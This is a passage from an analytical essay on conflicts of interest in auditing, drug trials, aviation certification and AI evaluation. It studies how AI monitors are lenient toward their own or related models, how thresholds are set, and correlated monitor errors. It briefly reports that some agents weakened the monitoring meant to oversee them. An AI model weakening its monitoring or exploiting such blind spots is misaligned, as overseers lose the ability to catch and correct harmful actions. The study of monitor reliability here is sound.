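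Investors can also want a flattering rating. American life insurers must hold more capital against riskier bonds, so a generous rating saves them money. *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares bonds that the same company issued and insurers held in the same quarter. Privately rated bonds, whose ratings are unpublished, carried capital charges about 1.9 percentage points lower than comparable publicly rated bonds. Yet among bonds with the same rating, the privately rated ones paid almost one percentage point more in interest, which suggests they were riskier. After a 2021 reform tied capital charges more closely to ratings, the insurers it affected most bought more privately rated bonds. An insurer that covers AI developers could face the same temptation if its regulator based its capital requirements on the developers' safety scores.

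Regulators struggled to act on this problem. The Royal Gazette reports that the National Association of Insurance Commissioners examined 109 securities that its own staff had rated and found that later private ratings were three notches higher on average. The association retracted the study after the industry objected. Since January 2026 it has been able to override a private rating that differs from its own analysis by more than three notches, according to Insurance Business' *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper*. This power resembles Gujarat's repeat checks, but it allows errors much larger than the effects measured by Jiang and colleagues and by Baghai and Becker.

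### Who pays for a drug trial

Medical research shows that a sponsor can get better results from studies that look sound. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, reviewed 75 papers on how industry funding relates to the results of drug and device studies. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of independently funded studies reported success, about 64 percent of sponsored ones would. The standard checks for bias, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, did not explain the difference.

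Part of the gap may be innocent, because companies have good reason to pay for trials of drugs that already look promising. But a company can also compare its drug with a weak alternative, or publish only the trials that went well. A reviewer who checks how carefully the researchers ran the trial may miss both. An AI developer could do much the same by publishing only its most favorable cyberattack test result.

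The review's other main result is that sponsored studies were only 0.83 times as likely as other studies to draw conclusions that agreed with their own results. A promising drug can't explain this difference, but the figure comes from just six papers. The review provides less evidence on how much sponsorship exaggerates a drug's benefits. *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*, WONCA's summary for family doctors, notes that 19 papers measured the size of the effect but reported it too differently for the reviewers to combine.

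### Auditors who believe their own numbers

Gujarat's auditors must have known they were inventing readings. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, studied auditors who may have been trying to be accurate. They gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those hired by the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those hired by the investor, although nobody stood to gain or lose anything.

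The auditors had good reason to be careful, because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title. The gap might be bigger with a real client and real fees.

In a second experiment, 112 people worked in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. They negotiated the sale of a fictional company that a panel of professors had valued at $14 million. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenters a private valuation and earned extra money if it came close to the professors'. The sellers' agents still valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average valuation was $4.2 million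 below the professors'.

Some agents received a fixed fee, some a share of the result, and some the chance of future business. The type of payment had no significant effect on the private valuations, and the agents on a fixed fee were biased too. With only about nine agents for each combination of role and payment, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of payment type. A third experiment gave every agent a fixed fee and varied how well agents knew their clients. Agents who never met their clients seemed less biased than the rest, but the difference could have been due to chance.

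A nonprofit evaluator that takes no fee may still have this bias. But the agents in these experiments had first argued for one side, whereas METR does not advise Anthropic on how to sell its models. The result applies more directly to a firm that helps a developer fix a model and then judges it, or to a developer's own safety staff. Auditors in Gujarat changed their reports when their incentives changed, which gives some reason for optimism, but it is easier to stop someone from inventing a number than from sincerely misjudging an ambiguous one.

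### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides whether aircraft are safe to fly in the United States, has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its checks. Boeing selected, paid and managed the employees who did these checks on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

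In its final report, published in September 2020, the House of Representatives' transportation committee found that the arrangement created inherent conflicts of interest, and that Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to pass on important safety information. Some knew, for example, that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure.

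Delegation was one of several causes. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The pilots could have deceived independent inspectors in the same way if those inspectors had relied on Boeing for information. Because the case had so many causes, it can't show how much difference independent inspectors would have made, but it does show that a regulator may miss a danger that people working on its behalf already know about.

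In December 2020 Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the people who act for it, allowed them to speak to the FAA directly, and set penalties for managers who interfere with their work. In February 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing's reforms had reduced the opportunities for retaliation without eliminating them. The FAA took back the final safety check of each new 737 MAX in 2019 and of each new 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume some of these checks, with the two issuing certificates in alternate weeks. Comparing the faults found in the FAA's weeks with those found in Boeing's would be a rough test of whether the inspector's employer affects what is found.

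### Independence by permission at Meta

Before the 2020 American election, Meta invited outside academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected politics. The academics took no pay from Meta and had the final say over their main papers, but Meta's staff ran the experiments and handled the raw data. Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison observed the project as an independent rapporteur. In Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, an interviewer quotes him as concluding that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that the project was "independence by permission" and not a model for future work.

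The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape political views* reports that Meta mostly kept its promises to the academics. Wagner was concerned about less obvious kinds of influence. In the university's *Does social media polarize voters?*, he says Meta's researchers pushed to finish the papers about experiments that changed users' feeds before the others. The researchers did not expect those experiments to show big effects. A company can therefore shape the public's first impression of a project without altering its findings.

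In one of those experiments, the academics and Meta's staff gave some users posts in order of time for three months around the election and left others with Facebook's usual ranking. They found no significant effect on political polarisation. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues challenged the experiment in the journal *Science*, pointing out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to its ranking around that election. They estimated that these changes had cut misinformation in users' feeds by at least 24 percent. The experiment had therefore compared the time-ordered feed with a version of Facebook that showed less misinformation than usual, and might have had a different result in an ordinary month. The original researchers had warned in their paper that a different ranking method could give different results.

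Meta had an obvious public reason to suppress misinformation during an election, and nothing suggests that it did so to influence the study. But the case shows that an evaluator can control the analysis and the write-up while the company changes the thing being measured. AI developers also update their systems often, so an evaluator would need a dated record of the changes to know what it had tested.

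### How AI differs from smokestacks

The engineers in Gujarat could expose a false reading because they measured the same chimney again and compared the result with a legal limit. Someone with access to an AI model can similarly rerun a benchmark. But if two evaluators disagree about whether the risk of losing control of a model is "low", a third opinion may not show who is wrong. Repeat checks would deter made-up results better than they would correct sincere but biased judgements.

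Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms. An auditor who upset one plant could find another, and the researchers could assign auditors at random without sending them back to the same client. AI has only a handful of leading developers. With four companies and random assignment each year, an evaluator would have a one-in-four chance of returning to the company it had just criticised. Duflo and colleagues think a concentrated market can strengthen an auditor's incentive to protect its reputation, but they note that American experience suggests this isn't enough without regulation. They also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which would suit AI.

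An evaluator such as METR takes no fee but depends on access, so being given access again is its closest equivalent to being rehired. The trial in Gujarat supports having someone other than the company decide whether to grant that access. It is unknown whether the hope of access biases findings as much as the hope of a fee, and none of these studies measured it.

### A trial of AI evaluators

Researchers could measure this directly. They could take a model that anyone can download and train hidden faults into some copies, such as a habit of helping with cyberattacks when a request contains a certain phrase. Other copies would have no added faults. Evaluation teams would then test the copies without knowing which were which. Because the researchers had planted the faults, they would know when a team missed one, even without a settled standard for AI safety.

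The trial could vary three things separately, which the one in Gujarat could not:

| Condition | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The developer picks the team | A lottery picks the team |
| Continued access | The developer can end it | It lasts for a fixed term |
| Checking | No repeat tests | Another team repeats a random fifth of the tests |

This gives eight combinations. A central fund would pay every team the same, so that differences in pay could not explain the results. A later trial could vary payment as well. The people playing the developer would need a real stake, such as a bonus for each copy that passed, and the teams would need to care about future work. Each team should work under several sets of terms, so that the researchers could compare its findings under each, as Duflo and colleagues did with audit firms that worked under both systems.

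The researchers should count false alarms as well as missed faults, since a team might try to look independent by condemning everything. They should also ask readers who don't know the terms each team worked under to compare its conclusions with its evidence. This would detect the kind of mismatch Lundh and colleagues found in sponsored drug studies.

The number of reports a trial needs depends on the size of the effect. If teams missed 29 percent of the faults under one condition and 5 percent under the other, a difference similar to the change in Gujarat, the trial would need about 40 reports on each side to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If the rates were 29 and 21 percent, as with the accountants' approvals, it would need about 460 on each side. A small trial could therefore detect widespread dishonesty but would probably miss unconscious bias. These numbers would change somewhat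 because reports by the same team tend to resemble one another.

Such a trial needs no developer's permission, but the stakes would be smaller than in a real launch. A version with real companies could randomise questions instead of companies. If five developers each faced 20 questions about their models, a lottery could assign half the questions to evaluators the company chose and half to evaluators it did not. A second team would then check a sample of the answers from both groups. That would yield only 50 answers per group, and the developers would have to agree unless a regulator could compel them. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the bill's power to order repeat assessments could supply some of the data.

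## Are AI monitors lenient towards models from the same developer?

Evidence about human auditors doesn't apply directly to AI monitors, which earn no fees and have no clients to keep. When a developer uses one of its models to monitor another, the monitor may be lenient because the developer has a commercial interest in how sensitive it is, or because the two models are so alike that it overlooks the other's mistakes. Studies of related models usually find some leniency, though the amount ranges from none to very large. Most of these studies tested models as judges of written answers or code, not as working monitors.

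The developer's commercial interest and the similarity between its models need different remedies. If an outsider controlled the monitor's settings, the commercial interest would matter less, but the models would be just as alike. Using a rival's model as the monitor would reduce the similarity, but the commercial interest would matter as much as before if the developer still controlled the settings.

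### Who sets the alarm

A monitor typically scores each action for how suspicious it looks, and someone has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, 20 of them harmful. If the alarm triggers at 6 out of 10, the monitor stops 18 harmful actions and 1,000 harmless ones. If it triggers at 8, the monitor stops 13 harmful actions and 100 harmless ones. The higher setting spares users 900 interruptions but lets through five more harmful actions. A company that sells the agent will hear about the interruptions from annoyed customers, but it may never learn about the five harmful actions. This gives it a reason to choose 8, even if the monitor scores every developer's agents fairly.

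The developer also decides which activity the monitor covers. If the developer leaves out one research team's experimental projects, the published alarm rate may look the same. If alerts go only to the developer's staff, those staff decide which were false alarms and which belong in a public report.

### How researchers measure self-preference

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good outputs from others. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, defined it more loosely, as a model favouring its own outputs over texts by other models or by people. They distinguished it from self-recognition, the ability to tell its own outputs from those texts, so a model can favour its own writing without recognising it. They used "self" only to mean that the same model wrote and judged the text, without implying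 that the model has any notion of itself.

The looser definition also covers a model that prefers its own answers because they are better. To separate bias from quality, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had trained people rate 5,364 answers written by nine models, and then had the same nine models rate them. In simplified form, their statistical model is:

judge's score = a + b × (human score) + γ (if the answer is the judge's own) + λ (if it comes from a sibling model)

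Here a is how high the judge's scores are in general, and b is how closely they follow the human ratings. γ is positive if the judge scores its own answers higher than other answers that people rated equally good, and λ is positive if it does the same for answers from its developer's other models.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both favoured their own answers, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from other models in their own families. The Llama and Mistral judges showed no family bias, and one small Llama model marked its own answers down. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.00, but the best models' scores were so close that 0.02 could change their order.

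*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge's bias towards its own model family can be overstated if the quality of the answers is ignored. Judges from four families of freely available models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compared pairs of answers, 9,312 times in all. No model judged its own answers, so any favouritism was towards another model in the same family. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers an average of 0.620, where 1 is a win and 0.5 a tie. The other three judges gave them 0.544, so the Qwen judge scored Qwen 7.6 percentage points higher than they did. Comparing the Qwen judge's 0.620 with the roughly 0.460 it gave other families' answers would suggest a bias of 16 points, but part of that gap reflects the quality of Qwen's answers.

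The Yi judge scored Yi's answers 7.6 points higher than the other judges did. Looking only at the Yi judge's own scores would miss this bias, because it gave Yi's answers about the same score as other models' answers. Compared with the other judges, the judges from all four families favoured models from their own family, by between 3.4 points for Llama and 8.4 for Gemma. The Llama result conflicts with the finding of Spiliopoulou and colleagues, who used an earlier version of Llama and asked for ratings, not comparisons.

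Familiarity may explain much of this leniency. Language models work by predicting the next fragment of text, and to the judges, each fragment of a sibling's answer was on average about twice as predictable as one from another family. When Awuni and colleagues took predictability into account, the family effect shrank by 61 percent. This correlation doesn't prove that familiarity caused the leniency. The judges also had a fault unrelated to family, picking a different winner in 55 percent of comparisons when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

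### When the model's own answer is wrong

A strong model often has good reason to prefer its own work. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had eleven models each compare their own answers with those of seven others, on maths, general-knowledge and coding questions with known answers. The better a model was at a task, the more often it chose its own answer, and it was usually right to. On a set of maths problems, when exactly one of the two answers was right and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, it was correct about 97 percent of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose it 86 percent of the time.

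Both figures can be true because a strong model is seldom wrong when a weaker one is right. In a hypothetical set of 500 comparisons, each with exactly one correct answer, the judge's own answer is correct in 480, and the judge chooses it in 470 of those. In the other 20, its own answer is wrong, but the judge still chooses it in 17. The judge is therefore right in 470 of the 487 cases where it chooses its own answer, or 97 percent, but it recognises only three of its 20 mistakes. A monitor's job is to catch such mistakes, so a model's good overall record as a judge is weak evidence that it can be trusted to monitor itself.

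Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found favouritism even when the judge only had to decide whether work met a definite requirement. Twelve models wrote code and then judged whether each program would pass a series of tests. The researchers could check the answers by running the tests. For tests that a program failed, they measured how often each judge said it would pass. They then divided the judge's error rate for other models from the same developer by its error rate for unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no favouritism. They did much the same for instructions such as "no commas" and for medical advice.

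| Judge | Coding | Following instructions | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.91 | 1.16 | 1.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.62 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.20 | 1.11 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.94 | 1.04 | 1.02 |

GPT-5's coding figure is alarming, but it is a large multiple of a small number, because GPT-5 judged 97 percent of all the coding tests correctly. If it wrongly passed 0.5 percent of the failures by unrelated models, for example, it would have passed about 6 percent of its sibling's. Its only sibling in the study, gpt-oss-120b, is also a good programmer, and good programmers make subtler mistakes, which might explain the higher figure. Pombal and colleagues tested that explanation on GPT-5's judgements of its own code, where the original ratio was 20. When they compared only programs that were about equally hard to judge, the ratio stayed between 7 and 15 at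 most levels of difficulty but fell to zero for the easiest programs. Subtle mistakes therefore probably account for some of the effect but not all of it.

The other columns are much less alarming. On instructions, chance could explain the GPT-5 and Claude figures. On medical advice, the Claude and Llama judges were harsher on models from their own developer than on other models, though the researchers had no answers known to be correct for that task and used a majority vote of five models instead. Favouritism seems to depend heavily on the model and the task, so a developer can't assume that a monitor that judges medical advice fairly will also judge code fairly.

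### Models trained on another model's answers

Two models can be related without having the same developer. Companies often train a new model on answers written by an existing one, and the new model can pick up the older one's habits. A judge related to the older model may then overrate the new one, an effect called preference leakage. For example, in the experiment with two imitation data companies in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Claude preferred the model trained on Claude's answers.

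In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how the effect changes with the closeness of the relationship. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained "student" models on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the students. The score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of two judges' win rates for that student. If each judge gave its own student a 60 percent win rate and the other judge gave that student 40 percent, the average would be 50 percent and the score would be 20 percent, because 60 is 20 percent more than 50.

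| How the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| One trained on the other's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same developer, same series | 8.9% |
| Same developer, different series | 2.8% |

The effect was much weaker between models that shared only a developer, so a shared developer is a poor indicator of how similar two models are. The results also varied with the pair of judges. When Li and colleagues paired GPT-4o with Gemini, both judges strongly favoured their own students, but when they paired GPT-4o with Llama, the score was close to zero for both kinds of student.

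When asked to identify their own student models, the judge models did about as well as chance, while a small classifier trained for the task could tell the students apart 82 percent of the time. Asking a monitor whether it recognises a model's work would therefore be a poor way to find out whether it favours that model. Removing distinctive style or formatting from the answers reduced the leakage for the pairs that showed it most.

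Most companies don't say which models' answers they used in training, so a developer that wants an unrelated monitor can't be sure that another company's model isn't closely related to its own.

### Models that check their own actions

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) studied a situation closer to real monitoring. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which uses its own models as monitors and would presumably have preferred to hear that this works well. The researchers asked ten models to carry out tasks such as repairing software or handling email, and to rate how correct or risky their actions were. In some trials, the model rated an action in the same conversation in which it had acted. In others, the researchers copied the action into a new conversation and asked for a rating there.

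When GPT-5 rated its own repairs in a new conversation, it had about a 99 percent chance of rating a randomly chosen working repair above a randomly chosen faulty one. This fell to 89 percent when it rated each repair in the same response that contained it, mainly because it gave the faulty repairs higher ratings. In another task, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code when they rated it in the original conversation rather than a new one. In a simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation but 0 in the original one.

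Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. The leniency came from presenting the action in the conversation as something the model had already done. It mostly disappeared when another model had produced the action, which is some evidence that models don't generally excuse whatever appears in their own part of a conversation. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's repairs in the same format, it still ranked them correctly 99 percent of the time.

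A developer could easily miss this leniency. Companies often test a monitor on a fixed collection of examples written by people or other models, where it would look nearly perfect. They would see the leniency only if they tested the monitor on actions it had just taken. A simple remedy is to start a new conversation for each check. This largely avoids the problem but takes more computation, because the monitor has to process the whole record again.

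Letting the monitor reason for longer is a less dependable remedy. Chen and colleagues found that longer reasoning made judge models better at rejecting their own wrong answers. But Khullar and colleagues found no consistent benefit, and Pombal and colleagues found that extra reasoning didn't reduce favouritism in either GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. These studies all used models well behind those developers now run, and nobody has shown whether newer models are fairer.

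### What a second monitor adds

A developer can add a second monitor to catch what the first one misses. How much this helps depends on correlated errors, which are mistakes that two models make on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Suppose each monitor misses 10 percent of bad actions. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. If the misses have a correlation of r, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always miss the same actions, then:

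chance that both miss = 0.1² + r × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09r

| Correlation (r) | Both monitors miss | Of the first monitor's 100 misses in 1,000 bad actions, the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45 |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18 |
| 1 | 10% | 0 |

If the errors of two monitors have a correlation of 0.5, the second monitor is still worth having, but it catches only half as many of the first one's misses as it would if their errors were independent. A company that multiplied the two miss rates and reported that its monitors miss 1 percent of bad actions would understate the true rate more than fivefold.

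Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of how far two models' mistakes overlap. It starts with how often the models agree and subtracts the agreement that chance would produce between two models of their accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two monitors that are each right 90 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions would agree 82 percent of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agreed 91 percent of the time, κ would be 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5, which matches the row for 0.5 in the table. The full measure also accounts for how confident each model is in its answers.

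Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others to difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes more like each other's, even when they came from different developers.

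*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a larger collection of models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. A shared developer raised this rate by only about 2 percentage points, whereas two models that were both one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed about 13 points more often than two average ones. On another set of questions, a shared developer mattered somewhat more than accuracy did. On a task that involved matching CVs to jobs, the effect of a shared developer was small enough to be due to chance.

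These figures can't be used directly in the formula, because they measure whether two models give the same wrong answer, not how often two monitors miss the same bad action. Pombal and colleagues provide a closer measure. They looked at work that every model in their study had failed, and measured how much five judges from different families agreed about it beyond chance. Agreement was 0.15 for coding and 0.31 for instructions, though the second figure comes from only 60 requirements. If two monitors' misses were correlated to about that degree, both would miss between 2.4 and 3.8 percent of bad actions. By this rough estimate, a second monitor from another developer would be very useful, but less so than multiplying their miss rates suggests.

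Pombal and colleagues also combined the five judges by majority vote. On the coding tests, this cut GPT-5's ratio for its own work from 20 to about 4, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.78 to 1.29. The vote reduced bias most where it had been greatest, but some bias remained, probably in part because the judges shared some mistakes.

### The monitors that companies use

AI companies often monitor their own agents after the agents have acted. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement, in which a separate model reads the record of an agent's actions and flags anything suspicious. Employees then decide whether it was serious and how to respond.

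OpenAI uses one of its own most capable models to monitor its internal coding agents, and says it also uses older ones. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the system checked tens of millions of coding sessions in its first five months. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them during deliberate tests by OpenAI staff, and none at the highest level, which covers behavior such as scheming. The alerts went to OpenAI's own safety and security teams.

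OpenAI also reported that the monitor had caught everything employees had noticed and reported themselves. This is encouraging, but it tests the monitor only on misbehaviour obvious enough for a busy programmer to spot, not on actions that both the employees and the monitor missed. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to oversee them.

Anthropic monitors its internal agents in a similar way. Its programming tool, Claude Code, also has a monitor called auto mode, which decides whether to allow an agent's next action. METR has tested both companies' internal monitoring. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* describes a further trial in July 2026, in which Apollo attacked auto mode with Anthropic's cooperation.

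Apollo Research now sells a monitor called Watcher, which works with both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. According to Apollo's *AI Agent Monitoring*, it compares each action with what the user asked for, blocks risky ones before they happen, and keeps a record for the customer's security team. The customer can also change the rules. This gives customers, rather than the developer, control of the settings and alerts, at least for the agents they use. Watcher doesn't monitor agents inside OpenAI or Anthropic unless those companies choose to install it.

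Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* reports a 93 percent catch rate for the most serious failures and false alarms on fewer than 1 percent of harmless actions. Apollo produced these figures about a product it sells, so they deserve the same caution as a developer's account of its own monitor. A false alarm rate just under 1 percent could still interrupt a 500-step task several times, which gives Apollo's customers a reason to loosen the settings too.

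### Whose mind would have to be impartial?

Under the High Court of Australia's three steps, someone who objects to a developer's monitor must first identify what might lead it to decide on something other than the merits. The monitor has no salary, shares or reputation, so it has nothing to gain from a lenient verdict. Similarly, a shop's scale that reads heavy isn't biased in the legal sense, but a shopkeeper who chose it, set it and profits from it might be. The question is therefore whether the people at the developer who choose the model, set the threshold and read the alerts might be biased.

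A developer's interests can easily affect what its monitor catches, through choices like the one between 6 and 8. How worrying this is depends on the use. A developer has strong reasons to want a good monitor for its own agents, because an agent that deletes its code or breaks into another company's computers seriously harms it. It has much less reason to want the public to know how often that nearly happened. The worry seems more reasonable for the developer's published figures, and for monitors in products where interruptions drive customers away, than for the company's efforts to protect itself.

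The likeness between two models is harder to fit into the legal test. Justice Gageler's version, which looks at the integrity of the whole process, could probably cover it, since a lenient tool can distort a decision even if everyone who uses it is sincere. A model that approves its own code in the same conversation also somewhat resembles *Isbester*, where Hughes helped to decide a matter she had already worked on. But the High Court inferred Hughes's interest from what prosecutors generally want, and nobody knows whether the models' leniency comes from anything like a wish to be proved right.

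Researchers can test a monitor on the same case a thousand times, whereas courts ask what an observer might fear because they can't test a judge that way. Someone could collect harmful actions by agents from several developers, show them all to several monitors, and check whether each monitor misses more of the actions by its own developer's agents than the other monitors do. Awuni and colleagues made this comparison with written answers. With such results, people would not need to imagine what an observer might think about the models' similarity, but they would still need to consider the developer's interest if it ran the test, because it could choose the actions and decide whether to publish.

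### Would a rival's monitor be better?

A monitor from a rival company would usually be less familiar with the agent's habits, but it might also be worse at catching bad actions. Chen and colleagues found that models that are good at a task are generally better judges of it, and the developer's strongest model may be the best available. Suppose that model misses 10 percent of bad actions by unrelated agents and 13 percent by an agent from the same developer, while a weaker rival misses 20 percent. Replacing the developer's monitor with the rival's would remove the favouritism but let more bad actions through. Using both would catch more than using either alone. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, about 9 percent of the agent's bad actions would get past both.

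The rival would also have its own interests, whether or not the models themselves are fair. It competes with the agent's developer, so it might gain from a monitor that raises too many alarms about that developer's products. If two companies monitored each other, each might go easy on the other, hoping for the same treatment. A rival's monitor would also have to read the developer's code and plans, which gives the developer a good reason to refuse it.

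An independent company such as Apollo doesn't sell an agent that competes with the developers' agents, but it can have conflicts of interest too. It sells a monitor, Watcher, that competes with the developers' own monitors. It has also tested Anthropic's monitor and is assessing OpenAI's models for signs of subversion. Apollo could gain customers if the developers' monitors looked weak, and it could lose access if it annoyed the developers. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions rule out significant other business between an evaluator and a developer. Selling Watcher to businesses that use Claude Code or Codex probably doesn't break that rule, but selling it to Anthropic or OpenAI might. A developer can also buy the company that makes an outside tool, as OpenAI did with Promptfoo, which makes testing tools.

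Using another developer's model as the monitor still leaves a conflict of interest unless someone else also controls the settings. If Anthropic monitored its agents with an OpenAI model but still chose the alert threshold and received all the alerts, it would have removed most of the similarity between monitor and agent, but its own commercial interest would be unchanged. A customer that sets its own threshold and sees every alert has dealt with much of the commercial problem, even if the monitor and the agent come from the same developer. It would still need to know how many of the agent's bad actions the monitor misses.

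## Does the bias rule reach AI that a government buys to decide its own cases?

When a government department buys adjudication AI, it writes the specification, chooses the supplier, provides the past cases used to build and test the tool, and pays for it. The department is also a party to the cases the tool helps to decide. As with a developer's monitor, the conflict of interest lies with the people behind the software, not the software itself. How much protection the bias rule gives depends on who uses the tool and how the supplier earns its money.

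### How a specification can favour the buyer

A department can end up with a tool that leans its way without asking for one. Suppose two suppliers try their software on the same 1,000 benefit appeals, of which 400 ought to succeed and 600 ought to fail:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Good appeals wrongly refused | 60 | 20 |
| Bad appeals wrongly allowed | 20 | 60 |
| Correct decisions | 920 | 920 |
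| Total appeals allowed | 360 | 440 |

Both tools are right 92 percent of the time, so both would pass a test like Nevada's, which required 90 percent. But if each successful appeal costs the department $10,000, tool B costs it $800,000 more than tool A. An official who prefers tool A may sincerely believe it protects public money better, but the 40 extra people tool A wrongly refuses had no say in the choice.

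The objection is weaker when the department's own officers use the tool to make a first decision. The British Home Office has tested software that summarises asylum interviews for the officials who decide the claims. In its 2025 evaluation, it reported that the tool saved 23 minutes a case and that 9 percent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. An asylum seeker could fairly complain about a faulty summary, but the officials openly work for the Home Office and follow its policies, so an observer would not expect them to be as detached from it as a judge.

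People go to a tribunal to have the department's decision checked. If the department provides the software that summarises the file or drafts the ruling, one side of the dispute has influenced both the original decision and the review. The department employs Nevada's referees, but they hear appeals against it, so this stronger objection applies to their tool.

### The 48 pages in *CNY17*

The closest precedent is the High Court of Australia's *CNY17 v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2019), which did not involve software. A department had sent a reviewer prejudicial documents about the man whose case was under review. The man, known only as CNY17, said he was a stateless member of the Faili Kurd minority who would face persecution in Iraq. He reached Australia by boat in August 2013, and the authorities detained him on Christmas Island. In March 2015 he broke a window there,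 for which he later pleaded guilty and had to pay $820.60. After a friend died that November, he took part in protests and was charged with spitting at a guard and breaking another window. The authorities moved him to a prison on the mainland.

When he applied for a protection visa in September 2016, he disclosed the conviction and the pending charges. An official was not satisfied that Australia owed him protection and refused the visa. The case then went automatically to the Immigration Assessment Authority, a body, since abolished, that reviewed certain refusals on paper. The Authority normally could not interview applicants or accept new information, but it had to consider any documents that the secretary, the head of the department, thought relevant and sent to it.

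The department sent the Authority 48 pages that had no bearing on whether the man needed protection. They referred to "aggressive and/or challenging behaviour", many unspecified incidents, a police investigation into a riot, and an interview with the National Security Monitoring Section. One email recorded that he was "no longer of interest to Det Intel", a phrase that nobody explained to the court. The Authority had no power to refuse him on character grounds, because a different tribunal handled such cases. In May 2017 the Authority upheld the refusal. It wrote that it had considered the secretary's material, but did not mention the 48 pages. The man found out about them only when he went to court.

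Three of the four judges in the lower courts found no apprehended bias. The High Court disagreed by three votes to two, quashed the decision and sent the case to a different reviewer.

Justices Nettle and Gordon relied on four features together. The secretary had labelled the documents relevant, the Authority had to consider them, they were prejudicial, and the applicant did not know about them. An observer might fear that the documents had led the reviewer to think the applicant was unfit to hold a visa or should not be believed. The judges thought a reviewer could not remove that risk by putting the documents aside, because their effect might be subconscious. Inviting the applicant to comment might have removed it.

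Justice Edelman reached the same result but placed more emphasis on the reviewer's position and on what the reviewer did not say. The reviewer belonged to the executive government and lacked a judge's security of tenure. The reviewer also never wrote that the irrelevant pages carried no weight, though they made up a very large part of the file.

Chief Justice Kiefel and Justice Gageler dissented. They agreed that the department should not have sent the pages, and that even a professional decision-maker is not "a passionless thinking machine". But they thought the pages mostly added detail to what the man had already disclosed. They contrasted his case with an earlier one in which a reviewer had learned that an applicant faced a charge of serious sexual assault, which was disturbing enough to stay in anyone's mind. Unlike Edelman, they took the reviewer's silence as a sign that the reviewer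 had recognised the pages as irrelevant and discarded them.

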